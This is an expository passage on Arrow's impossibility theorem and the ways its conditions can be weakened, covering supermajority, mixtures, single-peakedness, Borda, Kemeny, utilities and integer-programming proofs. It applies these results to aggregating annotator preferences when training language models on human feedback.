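Arrow's original theorem assumed non-imposition and monotonicity where later versions assume Pareto efficiency (Mossel, 2009, *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*). Non-imposition means that the rule does not fix any pair's order in advance, and monotonicity means that raising an alternative in voters' rankings never lowers it in the result. Together with independence, these two conditions imply Pareto efficiency, which Arrow used directly in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (first published in 1951).

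Some proofs identify the dictator without following groups of voters. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, all voters start with b in last place and move it to first place one after another. By Pareto efficiency, b starts last in the collective ordering and ends first. It can never rank between two other alternatives. Suppose the collective ordering were a, b, c while every voter ranked b either first or last. All voters could then move c above a without changing how they rank b against a or c. By independence, a would stay above b and b above c, but Pareto efficiency would now require c above a. So b jumps from last to first when one particular voter moves it, and that voter is the dictator.

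If voters may tie alternatives, a dictator can leave some pairs undecided. In *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, Mossel and Tamuz (2009) identify exactly which rules satisfy Arrow's conditions in this case. In their example, a company ranks four options, and the chief executive's preference decides any pair she does not tie. If she is indifferent between x and y, the choice may pass to a subordinate, and if he is indifferent too, x can win by default. If she is indifferent between z and w, the other employees can decide by majority vote, provided the rule has already fixed where those two stand relative to the other options. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. But she could not leave x and y to one person, y and z to another, and x and z to a third, because their choices might form a cycle.

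The voters in the theorem can also be criteria. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine someone who ranks cars by price, by a magazine's rating and by fuel consumption. If this person prefers one car to another whenever all the criteria do, and compares any two cars only by how each criterion orders them, the resulting preferences either follow one criterion throughout or are intransitive. The same applies when a developer treats written principles as voters. If principles of helpfulness and harmlessness each give a strict ranking of the responses, a rule that satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence must follow the same principle for every pair.

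Osborne and Rubinstein argue that the theorem shows at most that the order of two alternatives cannot depend only on how people rank those two. They reject the common reading that it proves nobody can aggregate a group's preferences. The Borda count treats all annotators equally and is Pareto efficient, so Mishra goes too far in concluding that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model on human feedback while treating all annotators equally. The theorem also does not concern uniqueness. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model's documentation. The better argument for this is that many rules satisfy both Pareto efficiency and anonymity, so two developers with the same annotators could choose different ones.

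### What remains without Pareto efficiency

Giving up Pareto efficiency to keep independence and anonymity gains little, as the economist Robert Wilson showed in 1972. In one of his theorems, he replaced Pareto efficiency with the much weaker condition that no pair has the same strict order on every profile. Tanaka (2003), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*, states the conclusion that unless the rule always ties everything, it has either a dictator or an inverse dictator, a voter whose strict preferences the rule always reverses. Neither is compatible with anonymity, so the only rule left is the one that always ties everything.

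Wilson's more general theorem assumes independence alone. As Cato and Sekiguchi (2010) state it in *A Generalization of Campbell and Kelly's Trade-off Theorem*, every rule that satisfies independence divides the alternatives into blocks and ranks the blocks in a fixed order that no voter can affect. Each block has a dictator, has an inverse dictator, is completely tied, or contains exactly two alternatives. In a block of two, the voters can decide by majority or by any other method.

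Mossel's proof for strict rankings shows why larger blocks do not allow such freedom. Suppose voter 1 can change the result between a and b in one profile, and voter 2 can change the result between b and c in another. We can build a new profile in which everyone except voter 1 ranks a and b as in the first profile, and everyone except voter 2 ranks b and c as in the second. We can then choose how each voter ranks c and a so that all rankings stay transitive, whatever voter 1 does about a and b and voter 2 about b and c. This settles the result between c and a. Voter 1 can now rank a and b, and voter 2 can rank b and c, so that the three results form a cycle. To avoid this, one voter must control all the pairs in the block that are open to influence.

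Without ties, this description is complete, and it explains the small numbers in the table at the start. For three voters and three alternatives, independence leaves about 17 million ways of deciding the pairs. By Mossel's theorem, only 1,536 of them always produce an ordering. Six are fixed rankings, and six copy or reverse one voter's ranking. The other 1,524 place one alternative permanently at the top or bottom and let the voters decide between the remaining two. Adding Pareto efficiency leaves only the three rules that copy a voter. Adding anonymity instead leaves 90 rules, which are the six fixed rankings and 84 that decide one pair by the number of votes on each side.

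A rule can also give up anonymity and let different people decide different blocks. Cato and Sekiguchi consider three people and six alternatives. If one person orders three of the alternatives, another orders two, and the sixth stands alone, the rule fixes 11 of the 15 pairs in advance. If each person instead decides one pair, power is more equal, but the rule fixes 12. They generalize Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly's 1993 theorem that a rule satisfying independence must fix at least half of all pairs unless some individual decides at least half of them.

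Anonymity rules out a dictator in any block, so votes matter only in blocks of two alternatives. With 10 alternatives, votes can decide at most 5 of the 45 pairs, and with 100, at most 50 of the 4,950 pairs, or about 1 percent.

All these theorems require an ordering on every profile, but a procedure can satisfy all three axioms and return an ordering on nearly every profile. One such procedure ranks each pair as in the fixed ranking abc unless every voter prefers the opposite order. It returns a cycle when everyone prefers c to a, someone prefers a to b, and someone prefers b to c. With three voters, that happens on 12 of the 216 profiles, as many as under majority voting. With ten voters, it happens on fewer than one profile in 1,000. However, the voters almost never change the result. Mossel and Tamuz cite a more general theorem for strict rankings. If a procedure satisfies independence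 and returns an ordering on nearly all profiles, then on most profiles it agrees with a rule that satisfies independence and always returns an ordering, such as a fixed ranking or a dictatorship.

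## What must be weakened for all three to hold

Besides Pareto efficiency and anonymity, the impossibility proof required the collective result to be an ordering, the rule to accept every profile, independence to apply at full strength, and voters to supply only rankings. Relaxing any one of these four premises allows an anonymous and Pareto-efficient rule, though each relaxation has a different drawback.

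### Results that are not orderings

If the collective ranking need not be complete, a rule can rank a above b when every voter does and leave all other pairs unranked. This rule satisfies all three axioms. Its result, the unanimity relation, is transitive because voters who all rank a above b and b above c also all rank a above c.

Amartya Sen pointed out in 1969 that a rule can also keep completeness if it ties the disputed pairs. Strict preference is still transitive, but ties are not. For example, if three voters rank three options abc, bca and bac, they all prefer b to c but disagree about the other two pairs, so the rule ranks b above c and ties a with both. No reward model could represent that result, because if a has the same score as b and the same score as c, then b and c must have equal scores.

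The rule leaves most pairs tied. On the cyclic profile abc, bca, cab, it ties all three alternatives. With random strict rankings, it ties on average three-quarters of pairs when there are three voters and 511 out of 512 when there are ten. If one annotator in a thousand disagrees with the rest about which of two responses is better, the rule ties them.

A more decisive rule is impossible if voters hold strict rankings and strict collective preference must be transitive. The first step of the impossibility proof extends a group's power from one pair to every pair. It uses only the transitivity of strict preference, so it still works here. The next step uses two decisive groups, G and H, and the following profile.

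| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | xyz |
| Only in G | zxy |
| Only in H | yzx |
| In neither | zyx |

Suppose everyone in decisive group G prefers x to y, everyone in decisive group H prefers y to z, and only the voters in both groups prefer x to z. The rule ranks x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. If no voter were in both groups, this ranking would violate Pareto efficiency, so any two decisive groups must overlap. The overlap is also decisive. Taking overlaps repeatedly leads to one smallest decisive group, which every other decisive group contains. Under anonymity, this group must stay the same when voters trade places, so it contains every voter. If the rule ever ranked one option strictly above another with only a smaller set of voters in support, that set would be decisive too. The rule can therefore rank x strictly above y only when all voters do.

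Without anonymity, the smallest decisive group may be an oligarchy, a committee that prevails when its members agree and in which each member can block the others. Allan Gibbard identified these oligarchies in 1969 for complete collective preferences, and John Weymark extended the theorem in 1984 to transitive collective preferences that may be incomplete. With anonymity, the oligarchy must include every voter, so each voter has a veto.

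A weaker requirement is that strict preferences never form a cycle. On a finite list, this guarantees an alternative with nothing ranked above it, which is enough to make a choice. With three alternatives, a rule can meet this requirement by ranking one above another when more than two-thirds of the voters prefer it, and tying them otherwise. A cycle would have three steps, and each voter can agree with at most two of them, so the steps cannot all have more than two-thirds support. Suppose four voters rank the alternatives abc, three rank them bca and three rank them cab. Seven of the ten prefer a to b and seven prefer b to c, so the rule ranks a above b and b above c. It ties a with c, which leaves a as the only alternative with nothing above it, although six voters prefer c to a. By the same argument, k alternatives require a share above (k − 1)/k, which for 100 responses means more than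 99 percent.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) reviews several decades of work on such relaxations and reports that the resulting rules proved highly objectionable, usually because they contain weak forms of dictatorship or violate another condition that people consider indispensable. The supermajority rule avoids dictatorship but leaves many pairs undecided.

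If the result may even contain cycles, pairwise majority voting qualifies, but then the group may have no best alternative.

### Mixtures of alternatives

Brandl and Brandt give up transitivity and still obtain a best outcome by allowing mixtures. In their example, 100 delegates choose among four budget proposals. Of the delegates, 25 rank the proposals ABCD, 20 BACD, 45 CADB and 10 DBCA. A majority of 70 to 30 prefers A to B, while majorities of 55 to 45 prefer B to C and C to A. D loses to both A and C by 90 to 10, so every proposal loses to at least one other.

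A budget can combine proposals, however. To compare two mixtures, the rule pairs each proposal in the first with each in the second, multiplies their weights by the majority margin between them, and adds up the products. If the total is positive, the first mixture is collectively preferred. For example, half A and half C beats B because A beats B by 40 and C loses to B by only 10. The minimax theorem from game theory guarantees that some mixture loses to no other. Here it is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C, which allocates 25 percent of the budget to education, 26.7 percent to transportation, 30 percent to health and 18.3 percent to the military. Withdrawing D would not change this mixture. On the profile abc, bca, cab, the corresponding mixture gives each alternative a third.

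Brandl and Brandt prove that this is the only anonymous rule that satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence when voters may rank the pure alternatives in any way. The theorem assumes that preferences over mixtures are continuous and convex and meet a symmetry condition. It implies that each voter must prefer whichever of two mixtures is more likely to give the better result when one alternative is drawn at random from each. A delegate who ranks four proposals A, B, C, D from best to worst must therefore prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to the certainty of B, even if A is barely better than B and C would be ruinous.

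That is a serious drawback, because someone who maximizes expected utility would weigh how bad C is. Brandl and Brandt show that for such voters anonymous aggregation is possible only if each voter divides the alternatives into two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, in which case the rule is approval voting. They defend their assumption partly by citing experiments in which people systematically depart from expected utility. But the assumption also implies that a voter with a consistent ranking of the four proposals can have cyclic preferences over their mixtures. Mixing the alternatives must also make sense, as it does for money or for the probabilities with which a language model gives different answers. A committee with one post to fill could mix candidates only by drawing lots.

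### Single-peaked rankings

The domain offers a way to keep strict orderings and pure alternatives. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, such as four answers to the same question in order of length, from a (shortest) to d (longest). A ranking is single-peaked on this line if it has a favorite and, on each side of the favorite, ranks nearer alternatives above more distant ones. It may compare alternatives on opposite sides of the favorite in any way. Five voters with single-peaked rankings might hold these:

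| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | abcd |
| 2 | bcda |
| 3 | cbad |
| 4 | cdba |
| 5 | dcba |

Majorities prefer c to b (3 to 2), c to d (4 to 1), c to a (4 to 1), b to d (3 to 2), b to a (4 to 1) and d to a (3 to 2). This gives the ordering cbda, which none of the five voters holds. Its top alternative, c, is the favorite of the median voter, who is third when the voters line up by their favorites (a, b, c, c, d).

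Majority preferences cannot form a cycle among any three alternatives x, y and z, with y in the middle, because a voter with a single-peaked ranking never puts y last among the three. If majorities preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x, at least one voter would prefer both z to x and x to y, since any two majorities share a voter. That voter would rank y last, which is a contradiction. A cycle in the other direction would require a voter who prefers x to z and z to y, and so also ranks y last. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so majority preference is a strict ordering and pairwise majority voting satisfies all three axioms without weakening any of them. With an even number, ties can break transitivity.

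The profile abc, bca, cab is not single-peaked on any line, because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle of three alternatives last, and here each alternative comes last for some voter. Dasgupta and Maskin show more generally that, among voting rules, an extension of majority rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, anonymity, neutrality and independence on any domain without Condorcet cycles.

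Single-peakedness excludes most rankings of four or more alternatives. The last-ranked alternative must be at one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last at one of the two ends of what remains, and so on up to the favorite. A line of m alternatives therefore allows 2^(m − 1) rankings, which is 4 of 6 for three alternatives, 8 of 24 for four, and 512 of about 3.6 million for ten. All voters must also share the same line, which is plausible for tax rates but much less so for a language model's responses, which differ in accuracy, tone and caution as well as length. Even where only length varies, an annotator who wants either a one-line answer or a full explanation, and dislikes anything in between, does not have single-peaked preferences. Brandl and Brandt quote a 2011 survey which concluded that the usual economic restrictions on preferences offer no satisfactory escape except in this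 one-dimensional case.

Single-peakedness is a property of annotators' preferences, so a developer cannot impose it. If their preferences are not single-peaked, a rule that relies on this property may return a cycle.

### Maskin's condition and the Borda count

Maskin's weaker axiom, modified independence, lets a rule use evidence of how strongly people feel. Two profiles must give the same collective order of a and b if every voter ranks a and b in the same order in both, with the same number of alternatives between them. A rule may therefore change its order of a and b when a voter moves c into or out of the gap between them, but not when a voter moves c from the top of a ranking to the bottom and a and b stay adjacent. This permits the reversal in the earlier Borda example, where c left the gap between b and a. It still excludes choosing by first places alone, as the Trump, Kasich and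 Rubio example shows, because Rubio's supporters moved him from first place to last and never ranked him between the other two.

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition and several others. He assumes strict individual rankings and a continuum of voters, so that only the share of voters with each ranking counts. The rule must accept every profile and satisfy anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness, the three conditions that May used for two alternatives. It must also be continuous, which means that if it ranks a at least as high as b on every profile in a convergent sequence, it does so at the limit too. Finally, it must satisfy ranking consistency, which means that if several separate groups each arrive at the same strict ordering, the top alternative in that ordering must also come top when the groups vote together. Pareto efficiency follows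 from these conditions, so Maskin does not need to assume it.

A simple case shows the core of the argument. Suppose voters hold only the rankings abc, bca and cab. Voters with abc or cab place a directly above b, and voters with bca place b two positions above a. By modified independence and anonymity, the order of a and b can depend only on s, the share of voters with abc or cab. When each ranking has a third of the voters, s is 2/3, and anonymity and neutrality force a tie, as shown earlier. Positive responsiveness then puts a ahead whenever s is larger and b ahead whenever it is smaller. The Borda count gives the same result, because a's lead over b is s − 2(1 − s) = 3s − 2 points per voter, which is positive exactly when s exceeds 2/3.

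If voters may hold only the rankings abc, bca and cab, anyone who prefers a to b ranks them next to each other, and anyone who prefers b to a ranks c between them. A voter's preference between two alternatives therefore determines how many others lie between them, so modified independence is equivalent to Arrow's condition. The Borda count then satisfies Pareto efficiency, anonymity and independence in their original forms on this domain, even though majority voting can cycle there, so the impossibility requires other rankings as well.

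With three alternatives, the theorem fails without ranking consistency. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules other than the Borda count that satisfy modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and Pareto efficiency, both for a continuum of voters and for any sufficiently large finite number. Maskin reproduces one of these rules as a formula, which amounts to a weighted Borda count. It divides the six strict rankings into two camps, with abc, bca and cab in one and acb, cba and bac in the other, and weights each voter's points by 6 plus the share of voters in that voter's camp.

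Suppose two voters hold acb, six hold bac and two hold abc. Under the ordinary Borda count, a and b tie at 14 points. Under Gendler's rule, the first eight voters belong to one camp and each have a weight of 6.8, the other two each have a weight of 6.2, and b beats a by 94 to 92.8. Such a rule formally treats voters equally, but each voter's influence depends on how many others are in the same camp. Merging two electorates changes the weights, so the rule violates ranking consistency. The exception seems to be specific to three alternatives, since a later paper is titled *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024).

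Using the Borda count also means accepting a particular way of comparing people. One voter who ranks a two places above b exactly cancels two voters who each rank b one place above a. Maskin notes that none of his axioms mentions comparisons between voters and that this equivalence follows from all of them together. The equivalence is hard to defend for any particular pair of people, because a two-place gap may separate an excellent answer from a harmful one in one annotator's ranking and answers that differ only in punctuation in another's.

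### Young's condition and Kemeny's rule

Modified independence excludes one kind of spoiler, an alternative that changes the order of two others by moving from last place to first. An alternative that moves between the two can still change their order. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives an example with 100 voters and three serious options. A majority prefers a to b by 51 to 49, a to c by 54 to 46, and b to c by 68 to 32. The Borda count ranks them b, a, c. When strategists introduce three weaker options, each of which loses to a, b and c by majority vote, the Borda count reverses the order of the serious options to c, a, b.

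Young proposes local independence to prevent this. If a set of alternatives occupies consecutive places in the collective ordering, its members must keep the same order when the rule is applied to them alone. Removing alternatives from the top or bottom of the ordering then leaves the order of the rest unchanged. In Young's example, Kemeny's rule ranks the serious options abc with or without the three weak ones.

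Kemeny's rule satisfies local independence because it chooses the ranking that minimizes total disagreement with the voters. If the rule would order a block of adjacent alternatives differently when ranking only those alternatives, then reordering the block in the full ranking would reduce the disagreement inside it. Comparisons between the block and the other alternatives would stay the same, so the original ranking could not have minimized total disagreement.

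Condorcet's example with 60 voters shows how much of Arrow's independence condition is lost when only local independence is required. A majority prefers a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Kemeny's rule returns the ordering bca because it matches 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 of the voters' pairwise preferences, more than any other ordering. This breaks the cycle by reversing the narrowest majority. Local independence holds because the majority agrees with the order of both adjacent pairs, b over c and c over a. But b is ranked above a, with c between them, although most voters prefer a to b and a would win if c withdrew.

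According to Young, Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies local independence, anonymity, neutrality, Pareto efficiency and reinforcement. Reinforcement is similar to Maskin's ranking consistency but stronger. It requires that when two separate groups have winning orderings in common, exactly those orderings win when the groups vote together. The theorem applies to rules that may return several tied orderings, as Kemeny's rule does on the cyclic profile.

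Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, states the axioms in Young's original 1988 theorem more exactly. The theorem needs only faithfulness instead of Pareto efficiency, which means that a lone voter's preference between two alternatives must prevail. It also replaces local independence with a three-part condition on alternatives a and b that are neighbors in a winning ordering. First, their order must also win when they are the only alternatives. Second, the result of that smaller contest must depend only on how voters order the two. Third, if the contest is a tie, swapping a and b in the winning ordering must give another winning ordering. Lederer proves a variant in which continuity replaces the third part.

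The two weakenings of independence, modified and local, can lead to opposite results. Lederer uses a profile of seven voters, three with abcd, two with bcda and two with cdab. The Borda scores are 11 for a, 12 for b, 13 for c and 6 for d, so the Borda count returns cbad. Kemeny's rule returns abcd, which also puts d last but reverses the other three. Four voters prefer c to a and three prefer a to c, but five prefer a to b and five prefer b to c, so Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest of these majorities. In the Borda count, a loses points because four voters rank it third or last. No rule satisfies both modified and local independence together with the further axioms of each theorem.

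Young also defends Kemeny's rule with a model of error that goes back to Condorcet. Suppose there is a correct ordering and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability, greater than one half, independently of all other judgments. Then Kemeny's ordering is the one that makes the observed votes most probable. The Bradley-Terry model also treats labels as noisy judgments, but it assumes that errors become rarer as the gap between two scores grows. With complete data, its fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count. So treating annotators as fallible observers of one true ranking doesn't settle whether to use Kemeny's rule or the Borda count. That depends on whether people make as many mistakes about very unequal responses as about nearly equal ones, and the Bradley-Terry assumption that they make fewer seems more realistic.

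Kemeny's rule is also computationally intractable in general, as Lederer notes, although Young calls finding its ordering nearly trivial with six or fewer alternatives.

### Utilities that people share a scale for

Both replacements for independence are attempts to infer strength of preference from rankings, but voters could instead report it directly. Suppose each voter gives every alternative a number, its utility, and the rule ranks alternatives by their total utility. With utilities as input, Pareto efficiency requires a to rank above b if every voter gives a the higher utility. Independence requires the order of a and b to depend only on the voters' utilities for those two, and anonymity requires the result to stay the same if voters exchange their lists of utilities. Ranking by total utility satisfies all three, and it always produces an ordering because each alternative has a single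 total.

Here are utilities for the three voters of the cyclic profile.

| Voter | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (abc) | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 (bca) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 (cab) | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 11 | 19 | 15 |

The ordering is bca. But if voter 3's numbers were twice as large, the sums would be 12, 19 and 25 and the ordering would be cba. Doubling the numbers preserves voter 3's ranking and the ratios between the gaps in it. Summing therefore requires a common unit, so that one point means the same for everybody. A common zero is unnecessary because adding a constant to all of one voter's numbers raises every alternative's total equally.

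Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility returns if utilities can't be compared between people, even if each person's utilities show the relative sizes of the gaps between options. Suppose the result must stay the same when any voter's scale is stretched or shifted separately. Take two lists of utilities, U and V, in which each voter orders a and b the same way in both. For each voter, some stretch and shift turns the utilities of a and b in U into those in V, because two points are enough to fix a scale. Rescaling every voter in this way leaves the result for U unchanged, and the utilities of a and b now match those in V. By independence, the order of a and b must then be the same for U and V. So the rule can use only how each voter orders a and b when it ranks them, which is Arrow's original condition, and his theorem applies.

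Comparable numbers are hard to obtain. Maskin observes that a claimed preference for x over y is easy to check by offering the person a choice between them. No such experiment is known for the intensity of a preference. Choices between lotteries reveal a numerical scale, but it measures attitudes to risk rather than strength of preference, and it is doubtful that these attitudes should count when the alternatives involve no risk. People also have more reason to exaggerate when their numbers are summed, because anyone can gain by inflating the gap between alternatives, whereas nobody gains by misreporting a preference in a majority vote between two alternatives.

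One response is to fix the scales by convention. Relative utilitarianism scores each person's worst alternative 0 and best alternative 1, then adds the scores across people. This gives everyone a common unit but violates independence. If someone's favorite is c and they come to value it even more, the gaps between their other alternatives shrink, which can reverse the collective ranking of a and b. The Borda count is a cruder convention of the same kind. As Lederer puts it, a scoring rule in effect assigns every voter the same utility function, with values that depend only on an alternative's position in the voter's ranking.

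Comparisons of responses give a developer even less to work with, because a label records which of two answers an annotator preferred but not how much it mattered. With repeated labels from one person, a developer can fit a Bradley-Terry model for that person alone, and the resulting scores look like utilities. But their scale depends on how consistently the annotator chooses. Someone who chooses a over b in 95 of 100 comparisons gets a gap of log 19, or about 2.94, while someone who does so in 60 of 100 gets log 1.5, or about 0.41. The first annotator may simply have read the answers more carefully. Adding the two people's scores would give that annotator about seven times the influence on this pair, with no evidence that the outcome matters seven times as much to them.

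## Testing the axioms with linear and integer programs

Arrow's theorem covers the unrestricted domain, and majority voting works on single-peaked domains with an odd number of voters, but most domains are neither unrestricted nor single-peaked. In *Integer Programming and Arrovian Social Welfare Functions* (2003), Sethuraman, Teo and Vohra expressed the question of which rules a domain allows as an integer program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A computer can run the search, and if it finds no solution, the record of the search can serve as a proof that no rule exists.

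### The variables and constraints

In this encoding, voters have strict rankings and the rule returns a strict ordering. For every group S of voters and every ordered pair of alternatives (x, y), the variable d_S(x, y) is 1 if S is weakly decisive for x over y, and 0 otherwise. S is weakly decisive for x over y if the rule ranks x above y whenever all members of S prefer x to y and all other voters prefer y to x.

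| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | d_N(x, y) = 1, where N contains all voters |
| One of x and y ranks above the other | d_S(x, y) + d_T(y, x) = 1, where T contains everyone outside S |
| No cycle among x, y and z | d_H(x, y) + d_I(y, z) + d_J(z, x) ≤ 2 |

In the last row, H, I and J are the sets of voters who prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, respectively, in some profile. If all three variables were 1, the rule would rank x above y, y above z and z above x on that profile. The program contains one such inequality for every profile the domain allows and every direction in which three alternatives can form a cycle. A smaller domain gives fewer inequalities, so more rules may satisfy them.

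The value of d_S(x, y) depends only on who prefers x to y, so any rule described by these variables satisfies independence, and the table doesn't need a row for it.

Sethuraman and colleagues prove that the 0-1 solutions correspond one to one to the rules that satisfy Pareto efficiency and independence. Every such rule gives a solution, because it never returns a cycle. Conversely, any 0-1 solution defines a rule that ranks x above y on a profile if d_S(x, y) = 1 for the group S that prefers x to y. The second row of the table ensures that exactly one of x and y is ranked above the other. If the resulting relation were not an ordering, it would contain a cycle of three alternatives, which the third row excludes.

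With three voters and three alternatives, there are 48 variables, one for each of the eight groups of voters and six ordered pairs of alternatives. The first two rows leave 18 variables free, which allows 262,144 combinations of values. The third row adds 432 inequalities, two for each of the 216 profiles. Only three combinations satisfy them all, and each is a rule that copies one voter.

*A Study on Linear Inequality Representation of Social Welfare Functions* (Sato and Yamamoto, 2009) proves the same theorem with a longer program that has a separate variable for every profile and ordered pair. For three voters and three alternatives, it needs 1,296 variables, and independence is written as a list of equations between them. The longer program is the one to use for testing a weaker form of independence, because that means dropping some of these equations, and the shorter program has none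 to drop.

Anonymity requires d_S(x, y) to be the same for all groups of the same size. Let s₁(x, y) be the value shared by all single voters, s₂(x, y) the value shared by all groups of two, and so on. Using these shared values instead of a separate variable for each group makes the program much smaller. With ten voters and three alternatives, the original has 6,144 variables and about 121 million inequalities, while the anonymous version has 66 variables and at most 6,006 inequalities.

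### Two voters and three voters

With two voters, three alternatives and an unrestricted domain, a few lines of arithmetic solve the anonymous program. Let voter 1 hold xyz and voter 2 hold yzx. Both prefer y to z, so the middle term of the cycle inequality is 1 and the inequality becomes s₁(x, y) + s₁(z, x) ≤ 1. Because s₁(z, x) = 1 − s₁(x, z), this is the same as s₁(x, y) ≤ s₁(x, z). In words, if one voter can secure x over y against the other, one voter can also secure x over z. If voter 2 holds zxy instead, the same steps give s₁(y, z) ≤ s₁(x, z). Renaming the alternatives in these two inequalities produces a loop:

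s₁(x, y) ≤ s₁(x, z) ≤ s₁(y, z) ≤ s₁(y, x) ≤ s₁(z, x) ≤ s₁(z, y) ≤ s₁(x, y)

The loop ends where it began, so all six values are equal. Since s₁(x, y) and s₁(y, x) must add up to 1, each value is 1/2. This is the only solution to the linear relaxation, which allows any number between 0 and 1, so the integer program has no solution. The same loop holds for groups that contain half the voters, so the integer program has no solution for any even number of voters.

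With three voters, the loop again forces all the values s₁ to be equal, and s₂ is 1 − s₁. The two remaining 0-1 candidates are majority rule (s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1) and minority rule (s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0), which follows the minority on each pair unless all three voters agree. The profile xyz, yzx, zxy excludes both. Two voters support each step of the cycle "x over y, y over z, z over x", so 3s₂ ≤ 2, which majority rule violates because s₂ = 1. One voter supports each step of the reverse cycle, so 3s₁ ≤ 2, which minority rule violates because s₁ = 1.

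In the relaxation for three voters, every value of s₁ from 1/3 to 1/2 satisfies all the constraints. The cyclic profile requires s₁ to be at least 1/3. In the profile xzy, xyz, zxy, everyone prefers x to y, one voter prefers y to z, and another prefers z to x, so 1 + s₁ + s₁ ≤ 2 and s₁ is at most 1/2.

### Fractions as probabilities

For two voters, a value of 1/2 describes tossing a coin to decide whose ranking to adopt. If the voters disagree about x and y, each order has a probability of 1/2, and if they agree, their shared preference always prevails. For three voters, s₁ = 1/3 describes drawing one of them at random. This procedure treats the voters equally before the draw, but the voter who is drawn becomes a dictator.

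Sato and Yamamoto show that any random rule yields a solution to the relaxation if it ranks x above y with certainty when everyone prefers x, and if the probability that it ranks x above y depends only on how voters order those two. The cycle inequality holds because the probabilities of "x above y" and "y above z" add up to the probability that at least one holds plus the probability that both do. The probability that at least one holds is at most 1. The probability that both hold is at most the probability of "x above z", because every outcome is an ordering.

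The converse fails. For three voters, a random rule can produce the solution s₁ = s₂ = 1/2 when there are three alternatives, but not when there are six or more. With three alternatives, the rule tosses a coin between two orderings that agree on the pairs where the voters are unanimous and disagree on every other pair. On the profile xyz, yzx, zxy it returns xyz or zyx, and when the voters agree only that x is better than y, it returns xyz or zxy. For six or more alternatives, Sato and Yamamoto use Andrew McLennan's 1980 theorem that, on the unrestricted domain, a group's probability of prevailing must equal the sum of its members' probabilities. Two voters with 1/2 each would then have to prevail with certainty, but s₂ is 1/2. An anonymous random rule for six or more alternatives must therefore give a group of r out of n voters a probability of r/n, as drawing one voter at random does.

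### Fractions as ties

A value of 1/2 could also mean that the rule ties x and y. *Nondictatorial Arrovian Social Welfare Functions, Simple Majority Rule, and Integer Programming* (Busetto, Codognato and Tonin, 2017) uses this reading, from an earlier paper by the same three, to cover rules that return ties even when voters have strict rankings. Each variable can be 0, 1/2 or 1. If any of the three terms in a cycle inequality is 1/2, the terms must add up to exactly 3/2. If x and y tie, for example, z must be above both, below both or tied with both, and in each case the other two terms sum to 1.

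The solution for two voters fails this test. On the profile xyz, yzx, the terms are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, which add up to 2. These numbers describe a valid lottery, but if 1/2 means a tie, then x is level with y, y is above z, and z is level with x, which is not transitive. Busetto and colleagues show that on the unrestricted domain their program has only dictatorial solutions, so the three axioms cannot hold together even when the result may contain ties.

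On some domains, it matters whether the result must be strict or can include ties. Suppose voters may hold only abcd, cadb, dcba or bdac. No three of these rankings can produce a majority cycle, so majority voting works for any odd number of voters. But if one voter holds abcd and another cadb, both prefer a to b, and they disagree on a versus c and b versus c. Majority voting then ranks a above b but ties c with both, which is not transitive. Busetto and colleagues' results imply that on this domain no rule satisfying Pareto efficiency and independence ever returns a tie.

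### Arrow's theorem as a graph

Without the anonymity equations, the same constraints also yield Arrow's theorem. Two voters are enough, because Ehud Kalai and Eitan Muller proved in 1977 that a domain allows a rule without a dictator for some larger number of voters if and only if it allows one for two. For example, if majority voting works for three voters on a domain, fixing the third voter's ranking to one from that domain gives the other two a rule under which either can lose to the other.

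Let d(x, y) be voter 1's variable. Voter 2's variables follow from it, because voter 2 secures y over x exactly when voter 1 fails to secure x over y. The constraints can be drawn as a graph with a point for every ordered pair of alternatives and an arrow from one pair (x, y) to another pair (z, w) whenever the constraints imply d(x, y) ≤ d(z, w). In a 0-1 solution, the points with value 1 form a set that no arrow leaves, because an arrow from a 1 to a 0 would violate an inequality.

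A graph is strongly connected if one can follow the arrows from any point to any other. In such a graph, only the empty set and the set of all points have no arrow leaving them, so the variables are either all 1, which makes voter 1 a dictator, or all 0, which makes voter 2 a dictator. For three alternatives on the unrestricted domain, the loop of six inequalities above runs through every point, since its derivation works for voter 1 alone without anonymity. With more alternatives, the same loop connects pairs that overlap, and if x, y, u and v all differ, two arrows lead from (x, y) through (x, v) to (u, v). The graph is therefore strongly connected, so every rule for two voters has a dictator, and by Kalai and Muller's theorem so does every rule for more voters.

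This proof also applies to much smaller domains. An arrow from (x, y) to (x, z) needs only one admissible ranking with the order xyz and one with the order yzx. As long as enough such rankings remain to keep the graph strongly connected, dictatorship is the only option. A computer can check strong connectivity quickly, even in large graphs.

The test is less conclusive when the graph is not strongly connected. Some set of points has no arrow leaving it, but the corresponding 0-1 values may violate a constraint that involves three variables. Whenever the domain contains xyz and its reverse, voter 1 can hold xyz against zyx, so a voter who can secure x over y and y over z must also be able to secure x over z. This gives the constraint d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≤ 1 + d(x, z). The arrows already imply it if the domain also contains yzx or zxy. If the domain contains neither, Sethuraman and colleagues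 call the triple xyz isolated, and isolated triples cause the difficulties with fractions.

### A domain with fractional corners

The solutions of a linear program form a flat-sided shape, and its corners are the solutions that are not averages of other solutions. If every corner consists of 0s and 1s, then every corner is a rule, and linear programming can replace integer programming. This helps because computers solve large linear programs efficiently, while no known method does so for integer programs in general.

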